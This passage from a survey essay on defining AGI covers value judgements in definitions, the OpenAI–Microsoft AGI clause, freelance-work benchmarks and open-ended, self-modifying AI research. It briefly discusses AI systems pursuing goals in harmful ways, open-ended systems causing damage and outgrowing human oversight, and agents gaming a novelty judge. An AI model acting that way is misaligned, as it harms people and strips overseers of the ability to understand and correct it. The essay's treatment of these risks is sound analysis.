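Many definitions, including Legg and Hutter's, treat intelligence only as a means to given goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the instrumentality thesis. It allows Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to fill the world with paperclips, to be extremely intelligent. On another conception, recognising that paperclips aren't worth such devotion would be part of intelligence. Builders who followed the instrumental conception would produce machines that carry out their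 designers' goals but can't question them, whereas the other conception might lead to machines that challenge those goals.

The remaining choices are whether a definition must be measurable and whether it should require human-like processes. A common measure lets large institutions coordinate and automate their decisions, and weaker groups sometimes resist by insisting that what they care about can't be measured. Measuring something can also change it, as rankings have changed universities. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that definitions that ignore processes and consider only results steer money away from other research. They cite a researcher who knew of no grant offered in 2023 to study consciousness in AI.

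This last argument shows that a choice affects society, but not that values guided it. Researchers might ignore consciousness because they can't measure it, without having any view about its worth. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give a reason of this kind themselves when they argue that a definition shouldn't settle an open empirical question. If a choice were a value judgement whenever people cared about its consequences, choosing the volt as a unit would be one too. The argument is strongest for economic value, physical tasks and benchmarks, where somebody who rejected the values would have little reason to accept the choice.

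### Whether Levels of AGI stays neutral

Morris and colleagues began with the modest aim of creating a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this kind of aim deflationary, because people can share a standard without believing that it captures what intelligence really is. But they argue that the Levels of AGI go well beyond this aim.

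A standard that serves one of the three purposes best may not serve the others. Someone who worries mainly about human extinction would want levels that track a system's ability to act alone and acquire power. Someone who worries about harm that AI already does might want levels that track how often it misjudges job applicants. Morris and colleagues rejected Suleyman and Bhaskar's money-making test partly because it might create "alignment risks", meaning that a system might pursue the money in harmful ways. So avoiding such risks was one of their criteria, although they hadn't listed it. They also argued for a definition that testers can apply, but then asked for tasks whose value to people isn't only economic, even where these are harder to measure.

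Their model, the levels of driving automation, has drawn similar criticism. The Society of Automotive Engineers presented those levels as a way to simplify communication, but Debbie Hopkins and Tim Schwanen argued that they also promote a single, expert-led vision in which automation is the future of transport. The levels don't cover other choices, such as a town deciding to have fewer cars.

Much of this is right, but it doesn't show that Morris and colleagues hide their values. One of their six principles openly calls for tasks that people value. They don't say which people, and this matters more, because tasks valued by software engineers in California could give a different ladder from tasks valued by farmers in Kenya.

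### The value-neutrality trap

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six traps that make it harder to set good research goals. One is presuming value-neutrality, or treating a goal as purely technical or scientific when it involves political, social or ethical considerations. They say that people who define AGI fall into this trap when they don't examine the values in their definitions, as with universal intelligence. Another example they give is psychologists who favour a purely statistical definition of intelligence because cultural definitions vary. That variation shows that people disagree about values, and a statistical definition doesn't resolve the disagreement.

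They then consider the strongest alternative view, that AGI is a good goal for the field and only needs better definitions. They concede that Morris and colleagues have gone some way towards this. If a society adopts levels to control particular risks, anyone can see which values it favours by looking at those risks. They also concede that they can't rule out a future definition that avoids the traps.

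They reply that people usually want AGI as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with pursuing many specific goals. They also argue that the words "intelligence" and "generality" raise such high expectations that even careful definitions encourage exaggeration. If the field needs one overall goal, they say, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

None of these reasons shows that a better definition would still conceal values. They are reasons against organising a field around AGI, and someone could accept all three and still use a functional definition to compare two systems. The word "presuming" also matters, because an author who states the values behind a definition avoids this trap even if the definition is full of them.

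### AGI as a sum of money

The phrase "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter had legal force for several years. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had agreed that its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Their 2019 contract, made public in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, defined AGI in almost exactly the charter's words, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

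Such wording is open to dispute. According to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the news site The Information reported in December 2024 that an undisclosed agreement from the previous year had set a financial test. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this a stark departure from the charter. But The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profits as an addition to the old definition, so a system apparently had to meet both.

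The sum was based on what investors had been promised, not on any ability. If they had negotiated half as much, the profit required for AGI would have been half as large. Suppose two companies own identical systems that outperform people at most paid work. One has no competitors and earns $100 billion. The other earns almost nothing because a rival gives a similar system away. Under the financial test, only the first company has AGI. Fletcher and Vu Khan add that it is unclear what it would mean for AGI itself to "generate" the profit, and that such a threshold may reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do.

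In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In February 2026 they said the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they amended the deal again. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft also kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison reads it as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* states that the clause is gone. So when OpenAI welcomed the public to the AGI era in September 2026, the declaration had no effect on these payments.

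OpenAI seems to have lost some interest in the definition as well. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. That autumn he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would decide then what that meant, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*.

Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a test that counts money in another way. Fletcher and Vu Khan describe his "Economic Turing Test", which an AI passes if an employer tries it out in a job and hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Transformative AI, the term Mann prefers to AGI, arrives when AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. In a village whose only workers are a surgeon who earns $400,000 and ten carers who earn $30,000 each, an AI that could replace only the surgeon would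 cover 57 per cent of wages and meet the threshold, while one that could replace only the ten carers would cover 43 per cent and miss it. Counting workers instead of wages would reverse the result.

### What the Remote Labor Index counts

Economic value can be measured less crudely than by a profit target. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields including architecture, game development, video production and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and together they represent over 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000. An AI agent receives the same instructions and files as the freelancer did. Three evaluators then judge by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the result as the commissioned work, and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's.

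In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Mazeika and colleagues also added up what the successful projects had cost, which amounts to weighting each project by its price:

| Agent | Share of projects completed (per cent) | Share of total value earned (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

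Grok 4 ranks above GPT-5 by the number of projects completed but below it by their value. The two differ by about one project, so the reversal is weak evidence about how these agents compare. But it shows that a tester has to decide whether a $50 logo should count as much as a $5,000 building design, which facts about the agents can't settle.

Evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time on whether a project was acceptable, but this does not show that "a reasonable client" is a firm standard, because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 3 per cent of projects at random would also agree about 94 per cent of the time. When evaluators had to say which of two agents had done better, or whether they had tied, they agreed 56.9 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptability to fall as agents produce more complex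 work. They had tried detailed checklists first, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The choice of projects depends partly on what is easy to test. The index leaves out tutoring, which needs a client to talk to, and project management, which needs a team. It also leaves out work whose results take time to appear. Its 23 categories come from a list of 64 on Upwork, a freelancing site, so they don't cover work such as looking after a parent. Mazeika and colleagues warn that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded.

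In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published by Anthropic, reported scores of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Value judgements determined which freelance projects are on the list, but the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in thirteen months is a fact about what machines can do, whatever one thinks of freelance work as a measure.

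Value judgements also matter when someone draws a conclusion from the score. Saying that AI is four fifths of the way to "most economically valuable work", because 41.3 is about four fifths of 50, treats 240 freelance projects as if they represented the whole economy. In the same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that top its index of AI capabilities.

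### Describing without approving

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher Ernest Nagel replied to objections of this kind by distinguishing two things that people call value judgements. A characterising judgement estimates how far something has a certain property, and an appraising judgement approves or disapproves of it. In his example, a physiologist who counts an animal's red blood cells and finds it anaemic is characterising its condition. Most of us also think that anaemia is bad, but somebody who wished the animal ill could make the same diagnosis from the same count. Likewise, someone who deplores automation can accept that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 per cent of the projects.

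Nagel's distinction works well for people who apply a standard, but less well for those who set it. Doctors set the cut-off for anaemia where low counts begin to do harm. Setting it requires a judgement about harm, even if a technician can apply it afterwards without caring about that harm. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are concerned with the people who set the standard.

A more thorough reply is to state the standard in the claim. Their objection applies to "System A is more intelligent than system B" but not to "System A scores higher than system B on these 240 projects, counted equally", because a banker, a nursery teacher and a critic of the whole enterprise can all check the second claim and get the same answer. Someone still had a reason for choosing those projects, but the claim doesn't include that reason. Most benchmark results should be stated this way, and I don't think the reply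 can be refuted as far as it goes.

 

However, the careful sentence no longer mentions intelligence. People pay for tests because they want to know about intelligence, or about the future of work, and they soon drop the qualification. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova describes the same problem in research on well-being. She uses the term "mixed claims" for scientific hypotheses in which the definition of at least one variable depends on a value judgement, such as "Long commutes lower people's well-being". A researcher could replace "well-being" with "answers to question 7 of the survey", but the finding would no longer address what people wanted to know. Alexandrova thinks researchers should keep mixed claims but state the value judgements in them, find out whether anyone disputes those judgements, and consult the people affected.

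Stating the value judgements may not be enough. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where the philosopher Ahmad Elabbar found that openness about value choices does little for readers who lack the expertise to work out the alternatives. They expect the same of AGI, so they want the public to help define it, for example through citizens' assemblies. An easier partial remedy for benchmarks is to publish the result for every task, so that a reader who thinks carers matter as much as surgeons can apply different weights without any expertise. But readers can't reweight tasks that were left out, so people outside the laboratory would still need a say in which tasks are included.

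In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) admit that their label is evaluative, because calling one kind of system truly intelligent implies that others are not. But they say that their five conditions are not evaluative. One condition is that a system combines its senses in a single shared representation, and another is that it can revise what it knows without retraining. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on how it is organised, not on whether anyone approves of that organisation.

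Nagel's point again holds for each condition on its own, but it doesn't explain why Subasioglu and Subasioglu chose these five. They looked for well-established features of human cognition that current AI systems lack or only approximate. Someone who started from ant colonies would have five different conditions, which could also be stated without approving of them. The value judgement is that the human features are the ones worth building, and the word "True" in the label expresses it.

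### Anthropocentric and value-laden are different

These five conditions show that a definition can take humans as its model without implying that anything is good or bad. Similarly, "remembers as many digits as the average adult" uses a human scale, but someone could apply it without an opinion on whether remembering digits matters.

A definition can also depend on values without taking humans as the standard. For example, a ranking of systems by how much pain they spare animals of any species would rest on a strong moral view, but it would give no special place to human abilities, scores or interests.

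A definition combines a value judgement with dependence on humans when it chooses tasks because they serve human interests. OpenAI's charter does this and also measures performance against humans. Changing the definition could remove the value judgement or the human comparison without removing the other. If OpenAI replaced "outperform humans" with a fixed output per hour, the definition would no longer compare machines with people, but it would still favour paid work. If it instead counted every human activity equally, paid or not, it would lose that preference but still depend entirely on humans.

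### How far the objection reaches universal intelligence

Most of the eight choices barely apply to Legg and Hutter's formula. It doesn't favour paid work, and its sum can include environments where the agent has a physical body and ones where it doesn't. It doesn't depend on how an agent works internally. A firm or a swarm can count as a single agent if it takes in observations and returns actions. Nobody has to choose benchmarks, because the sum covers every computable environment.

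The argument about technology doesn't apply to the formula either, because a measure that covers flies as well as machines isn't a proposal to build anything. It becomes such a proposal only if somebody makes a high score a research goal.

The instrumentality thesis does apply. Each environment fixes what earns reward, and an agent gains nothing by asking whether the reward is worth having. A sufficiently skilled paperclip maximiser would score well in an environment that rewarded making paperclips. But Legg and Hutter needn't admire it, and they could use another word, such as "wisdom", for judging goals. Whether this is a value judgement depends largely on the word "intelligence". If they had called the quantity "average reward across computable environments", few people would accuse them of taking a stand on how to live. They would also have lost most of their readers, for the reason Alexandrova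 gives.

The choice of reference machine seems a stronger candidate for a value judgement, because it can reverse a ranking and no fact determines it. But a choice can be arbitrary without expressing values, as when a country decides which side of the road to drive on. Picking a machine that resembles Lisp because the software is available is similar. The choice becomes a value judgement when people pick a machine because it gives more weight to environments they care about. They have a strong incentive to do this, since an arbitrary ranking is of little use to anyone.

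The objection therefore applies less strongly to universal intelligence than to a list of benchmarks, where values determine what counts. Values mostly affect what the formula is called and how people use it, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't say which values they find in universal intelligence.

Those uses can fully reintroduce value judgements. The formula weights environments by how short their programs are, so an environment in which a mistake kills a patient counts no more than an equally simple one in which a mistake loses a coin. It also averages performance across environments, so an agent that does fairly well everywhere can tie with one that does very well in most environments and disastrously in a few. Neither feature is a problem for comparing agents in theory, but a hospital choosing a machine would be foolish to accept them. Philosophers of science call the underlying issue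 inductive risk, the principle that the more harm a mistake would do, the more evidence people should demand before acting on a claim. Someone has to decide how bad each mistake would be, and that can't be worked out from program length.

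## Arguments for research without a human-level goal

Chess programs kept improving after they overtook the best human players, and nothing special happened at that point. If intelligence comes in degrees, the same should hold for ability in general. Human level is then a useful point of comparison but not a natural end point for AI research, just as human running speed is not one for car makers. Universal intelligence is already a scale that does not use human level as a reference point.

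This argument gives a reason to drop the human-level goal but no replacement for it. Researchers who accept the argument have proposed several replacements, including learning quickly, forming new goals and making discoveries without end.

### Humans as one region in a space of minds

Minds can differ in kind as well as degree, so a single scale from less to more intelligent is probably too simple. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) describes a space of possible intelligences arranged around three nested levels. Immediate intelligence means choosing the best action given what a system senses, remembers and wants. Cumulative intelligence adds lifelong learning. Full-spectrum intelligence adds ten more features, including language, feelings, awareness and education. Real systems only approximate these levels.

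Human minds occupy one region of this space. Rosenbloom distinguishes humanlike intelligence, which resembles ours in form, from human-level intelligence, which comes as close as ours does to one of the three levels, whatever its form. A research programme can therefore aim for either one without the other.

The scientific case for looking beyond humans is that a single example of intelligence can't show which of its features are essential. French's islanders faced the same problem when they tried to define flight knowing only seagulls. But Rosenbloom admits that he based the full-spectrum level largely on human intelligence and current AI, so his map may be skewed toward them.

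He also doubts that there is enough room above human level for machines to keep designing much smarter machines for more than a few generations. This is a fair challenge to the idea of an endless scale, because if intelligence means choosing the best action, some tasks have a ceiling. An attentive child, for example, can play noughts and crosses perfectly. Chess turned out to have plenty of room above the best humans, but other abilities may not.

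### The claim that human intelligence is specialised

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue, like Chollet, that human intelligence is specialised, but they refuse to call it general at all. The group includes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. They say people define generality by what humans can do and then treat humans as the model of it. Evolution made us good at moving, seeing and planning in the physical world, and we don't notice the tasks we can't do.

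Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He plays much better than other people, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him easily. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both sides may be right, because a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program by hand but would die before finishing most of them.

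They also argue from limited resources that AI should specialise, since a system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. They therefore reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible. This rejection seems mistaken, because a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. Universal intelligence also gives most of its weight to a few simple environments, so an agent doesn't have to spread its effort evenly.

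The case for specialists is stronger in engineering. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on that one task. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that also folded laundry would predict proteins as well, but they allow that it might if it developed specialised internal parts. Because of that exception, their argument doesn't show that people should build many systems instead of one. GPT-6 Astra, a single model, did well on both research mathematics and unfamiliar games, although this doesn't show how it would compare with specialists trained at the same cost.

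They propose aiming for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can learn to outdo people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns, which resembles Chollet's definition. They reject his view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence, but their definition also uses human performance as a threshold. It includes only tasks that have "utility", to exclude infinitely many pointless ones. They don't define "utility", although any ranking would depend on its meaning.

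### Intelligence before there are goals

Measuring learning speed still requires somebody to set the tasks. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object to the same requirement in Legg and Hutter's definition, which takes the agent, its environment and its goal as given. They argue that general intelligence begins earlier, when a problem takes shape. A universal goal wouldn't help, because any action that served some goals would defeat others.

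They redefine intelligence as a process in which separate parts begin to coordinate and form new units with their own goals and values. They see this process in evolution, bee hives, a child's development and markets. In a market, buyers and sellers start with different ideas of what something is worth. As they trade and exchange information, a common price emerges, though no one set out to find it.

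To measure this process, Weinbaum and Veitas would combine how much the parts depend on each other with how many different behaviours the whole can show. A good football team has both coordination and variety, whereas a crowd moving at random has no coordination and soldiers marching in step have little variety. However, their formula for variety contradicts their description of it. They say that variety is greatest when the parts are unrelated, yet the formula averages the information that groups of parts share. Four people tossing separate coins can produce 16 different results, but the tosses share no information, so the formula gives them zero variety.

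Weinbaum and Veitas call their formulas preliminary and say it is unclear whether anyone can measure the process in general. They also concede that open-ended intelligence is hard to use for a purpose, because its products are unpredictable. We can say what eyes, money and courts are for only now that they exist. A laboratory that made open-ended intelligence its research goal would therefore have little way to tell whether it was making progress.

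### A formal definition of open-endedness

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) gives a testable definition of open-endedness. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, such as scientific papers, aircraft designs or game strategies. An observer who has seen the first t artefacts predicts a later one, artefact T, with error ℓ(t, T) and expected error E[ℓ(t, T)]. The observer chooses beforehand which features count towards the error, and this choice expresses what the observer finds interesting.

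The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However far ahead the observer looks, something still harder to predict comes later.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history makes any given later artefact easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student who follows the papers of a research laboratory. To add numbers, suppose that each paper contains one new idea and builds on all the earlier ones. A student who has read the first t papers misses every idea introduced after that, so the error on paper T is T − t:

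| Papers read | Error on paper 4 | Error on paper 5 | Error on paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The growth in errors along each row is novelty, and the decline down each column is learnability. If the laboratory never stops, it is open-ended for this student.

Random noise fails because it has no novelty, since later observations are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Suppose a screen shows random digits from 0 to 9. An observer who has worked out that all ten are equally likely will guess wrongly 90 per cent of the time, whether predicting the next digit or the millionth.

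A repeating pattern fails too. Someone who watches a traffic light for a few cycles can predict every later colour, so the prediction error stays at zero.

The learnability condition excludes other systems, such as Hughes and colleagues' example of a television that keeps switching to a new, randomly chosen kind of noise. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

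Nobody can observe a system forever, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness up to a time limit. For example, a person reading increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles might find them open-ended until the person's memory filled up. If the reader then forgot what a derivative is, later calculus articles would become harder to follow, and the learnability condition would no longer hold.

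### Which systems qualify

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as open-ended for human experts. As it trained, it kept finding strategies that surprised the experts, who could improve by studying its play. But it could make discoveries only in Go.

Two other systems invented or selected their own training tasks. AdA, an agent trained in simulated three-dimensional worlds with 25 billion possible task variants, gained new skills for about a month before novelty levelled off. POET trained agents on landscapes that changed along with them, and sometimes moved an agent to another landscape. This let agents cross landscapes that they couldn't learn to cross through direct training. POET will stop producing novelty once an agent can cross every landscape that its designers' settings allow.

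Hughes and colleagues judged the large language models of 2024 general but not open-ended, because a model trained on fixed data can't keep surprising an observer who can model that data. They noted that this reasoning weakens when developers retrain a model on the results of its own interactions with the world. It therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the leading models of 2026.

They also argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, because it would outdo every human at a wide range of tasks, and humans as a society keep making discoveries. A fixed data set is unlikely to teach a system to do the same, because people seldom record in full how they made their discoveries. The argument is plausible for science but weaker for tasks with a performance limit, where a system could surpass everyone and then have nothing left to discover.

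Some newer systems apply open-ended search to their own code. They build on the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement, and nobody found a practical way to build it. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with tests. It starts with one program that writes code, lets it modify itself, and keeps an archive of the versions that still work, because a version that looks unpromising can later become the ancestor of a much better one. Its designers fixed the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing which version to modify next, so the system can't change them. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides the search by how productive a version's whole line of descent is.

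Two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls them "fully open-ended". That label needs more evidence under the definition of Hughes and colleagues, because a system that can change every part of itself might still end up repeating the same few changes, which an observer would soon learn to predict.

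Evidence from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, suggests that people can help keep novelty going. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) studies how agents avoid semantic collapse, in which their output becomes repetitive. The users whose agents ranked highest for novelty said it was part of what they wanted, and one worried about exchanges becoming circular and "eventually producing nothing new". This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy novelty may have set up their agents differently. Even so, the most novel agents there aren't clear examples of machines sustaining novelty by themselves.

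### Grounding the search

A system that looks for new problems can find an endless supply of worthless ones. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, therefore give it a rule for choosing its next training task. In simplified form:

score of a task = learning potential + a · (distance from tasks already found) − b · (distance from seed tasks)

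A task has learning potential if the system can't yet do it fully, can learn to do it efficiently, and won't have to unlearn what other tasks taught it. The second term rewards variety, because without it the search might stay in one small area. The last term, called grounding, keeps the search near seed tasks that the designers care about. Without it, most of the programs the search generated as possible tasks wouldn't run, and most of those that did would be nonsensical.

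Suppose that the designers of a virtual assistant choose booking a train ticket as the seed task. The numbers are invented, and a is 1:

| Candidate task | Learning potential | Distance from tasks found | Distance from seed | Score with b = 0 | Score with b = 1 | Score with b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a similar train | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Plan a trip with three changes and a hotel | 5 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 6 | −6 |
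| Solve a maze of meaningless symbols | 7 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 4 | −44 |

Without grounding, the assistant chooses the maze. With moderate grounding it learns to plan a trip, and with strong grounding it keeps booking trains. Jiang and colleagues recognise that a strong grounding term can keep the system from finding unfamiliar tasks that would have taught it more, and they leave open how strong the term should be.

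They think some grounding is necessary because endless novelty isn't enough for general intelligence. An agent could master the open-ended video game Minecraft, but nobody should trust it to drive a car. They compare the generality of two models much as Bennett does, but only within a chosen set of tasks. By default, these are tasks that people do, would do or would benefit from. They say that across all computable tasks, even humans aren't generally intelligent.

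The scoring rule contains no human-level mark, and a system could follow it far beyond anything people can do. But people choose the seed tasks, and Jiang and colleagues want them to be able to change the seeds and weights during the search. The search therefore still depends on human interests. A continuum of intelligence can't replace those interests, because it ranks systems by how far they have gone without showing which directions are worth pursuing.

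### Who decides what is new

The definition of open-endedness has the same gap, because novelty depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse may find each design new but can't learn from it. An aerospace engineering student finds the designs new and learns from them. An alien with far greater knowledge understands the designs but finds nothing new in them.

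Almost anything can count as open-ended if the observer is weak enough. Suppose a program counts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an observer always guesses that any later number will equal the last one seen. After seeing t numbers, this observer's error on number T is T − t, as in the table for the student, so the counter passes both conditions. An observer who notices that each number is one more than the last finds no novelty in it.

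Hughes and colleagues reply that fixing the observer makes the definition objective and testable by experiment. They also suggest, but leave as an open question, that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if they all predicted roughly as Solomonoff induction does, giving simpler explanations more weight. In practice they treat humans as the most important observers, because the aim is to produce things that people value. The definition allows any observer, however, so it can also cover biological evolution.

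Researchers increasingly use a language model as the observer. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a language model reads the records of a community of AI agents afterwards and picks out new behaviour. The agents never see its judgements, which makes it harder for them to produce behaviour just to have it judged new. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) uses GPT-5 to score how much an agent's method differs from its earlier attempts, but calls measuring novelty an open problem, partly because two methods can look different without differing in substance.

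Hughes and colleagues welcome language models as guides because the models have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting. That is a limitation for anyone who wants a standard that doesn't depend on humans. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) argues that nobody can assume current models have a universal sense of what is interesting. The models also can't determine by introspection what they could still learn. In fields that human intuition hasn't explored, they may not be able to distinguish promising directions from unproductive ones.

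### Safety without a fixed objective

An open-ended system is unpredictable by design and often has no clear objective that its designers could correct. Hughes and colleagues therefore treat safety as a minimum requirement for any such system worth building. They warn that a system may invent things that people can use for harm, do damage directly if it acts in the real world while it explores, or drift into producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. They also warn that two open-ended systems could interact in a way that stops progress in both.

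The definition gives designers one reason to keep people informed. If a system's products become too complicated for people to understand, people can no longer oversee it or learn from it, so it also stops being open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues therefore want systems that explain or teach what they discover. But understanding isn't enough for safety, because a machine could design ever more effective poisons that were both novel and learnable for a chemist.

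### Whether more general intelligence is worth having

All these proposals assume that more general intelligence would be good. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) questions this on evolutionary grounds. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion, without general intelligence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy itself. Small bodies, varied diets and burrowing helped animals survive the extinction that killed the large dinosaurs, but researchers did not identify brain size as a factor. Larger brains may help individual animals, since larger-brained birds have lower mortality. However, larger-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

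The comparison of ages isn't fair. Horseshoe crabs are a group of related species, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species in a much older line of mammals. Klotz also lists survivors, but countless lineages that lacked general intelligence died out. The mass extinctions can't test the value of general intelligence, because no species had it at the time. Klotz accepts that the human experiment has barely begun, and he doesn't claim that only survival matters. Science, art and moral thought may be valuable even if they don't help a species last.

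Klotz's other argument is stronger. He says general intelligence seems to be the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it, because the abilities that cure diseases can also produce nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. Even an AI that shared human values could cause such dangers, since its power to change the world might exceed its ability to predict the results. Klotz wants the people who build general intelligence to show that the risks are manageable, though he doesn't call for a ban. This applies to open-ended research at least as much as to research with a human-level goal, because that goal gives people a point at which to stop and reconsider.

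### Many goals instead of one

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who object to AGI as the "north-star goal" of AI research, also reject a human-level goal, but they don't want to replace it with another. They criticise the presumption that AGI is value-neutral. They also argue that people who use the word seem to agree on an aim when they don't, and that developers who promise generality can put off deciding what a tool is for. Luck and incentives can also make a goal popular without good reason. For example, researchers neglected neural networks for decades while the AI industry backed expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules.

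They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals by many methods, and give more people a say in choosing the goals, including users, experts from other fields and the workers who label data. They also recommend spreading computing power more evenly among approaches.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also want researchers to be honest about when their work is exploratory. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis stated beforehand, while exploratory research looks for patterns in an area nobody understands well. They cite an analysis by Herrmann and colleagues, who found that most experimental work in machine learning is exploratory but looks confirmatory, because researchers design experiments to show that their new method is an improvement. A vague goal such as AGI makes this problem worse, since almost any good result can count as progress towards it.

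These recommendations support exploration. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps unpromising versions for a similar reason, in case they prove useful. But the recommendations don't support a single race to build an open-ended machine. Goldfeder and colleagues propose adaptable intelligence as a new guiding goal, and Hughes and colleagues present open-endedness as the way to superhuman intelligence. Either could become as vague and dominant a goal as AGI.

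Goldfeder and colleagues have a good argument for a shared goal, which is that clear measures speed up progress. But a measure doesn't have to cover a whole field. AlphaFold, their own example, had a precise target, the shape of a protein, and its designers could tell whether they had hit it without defining general intelligence.
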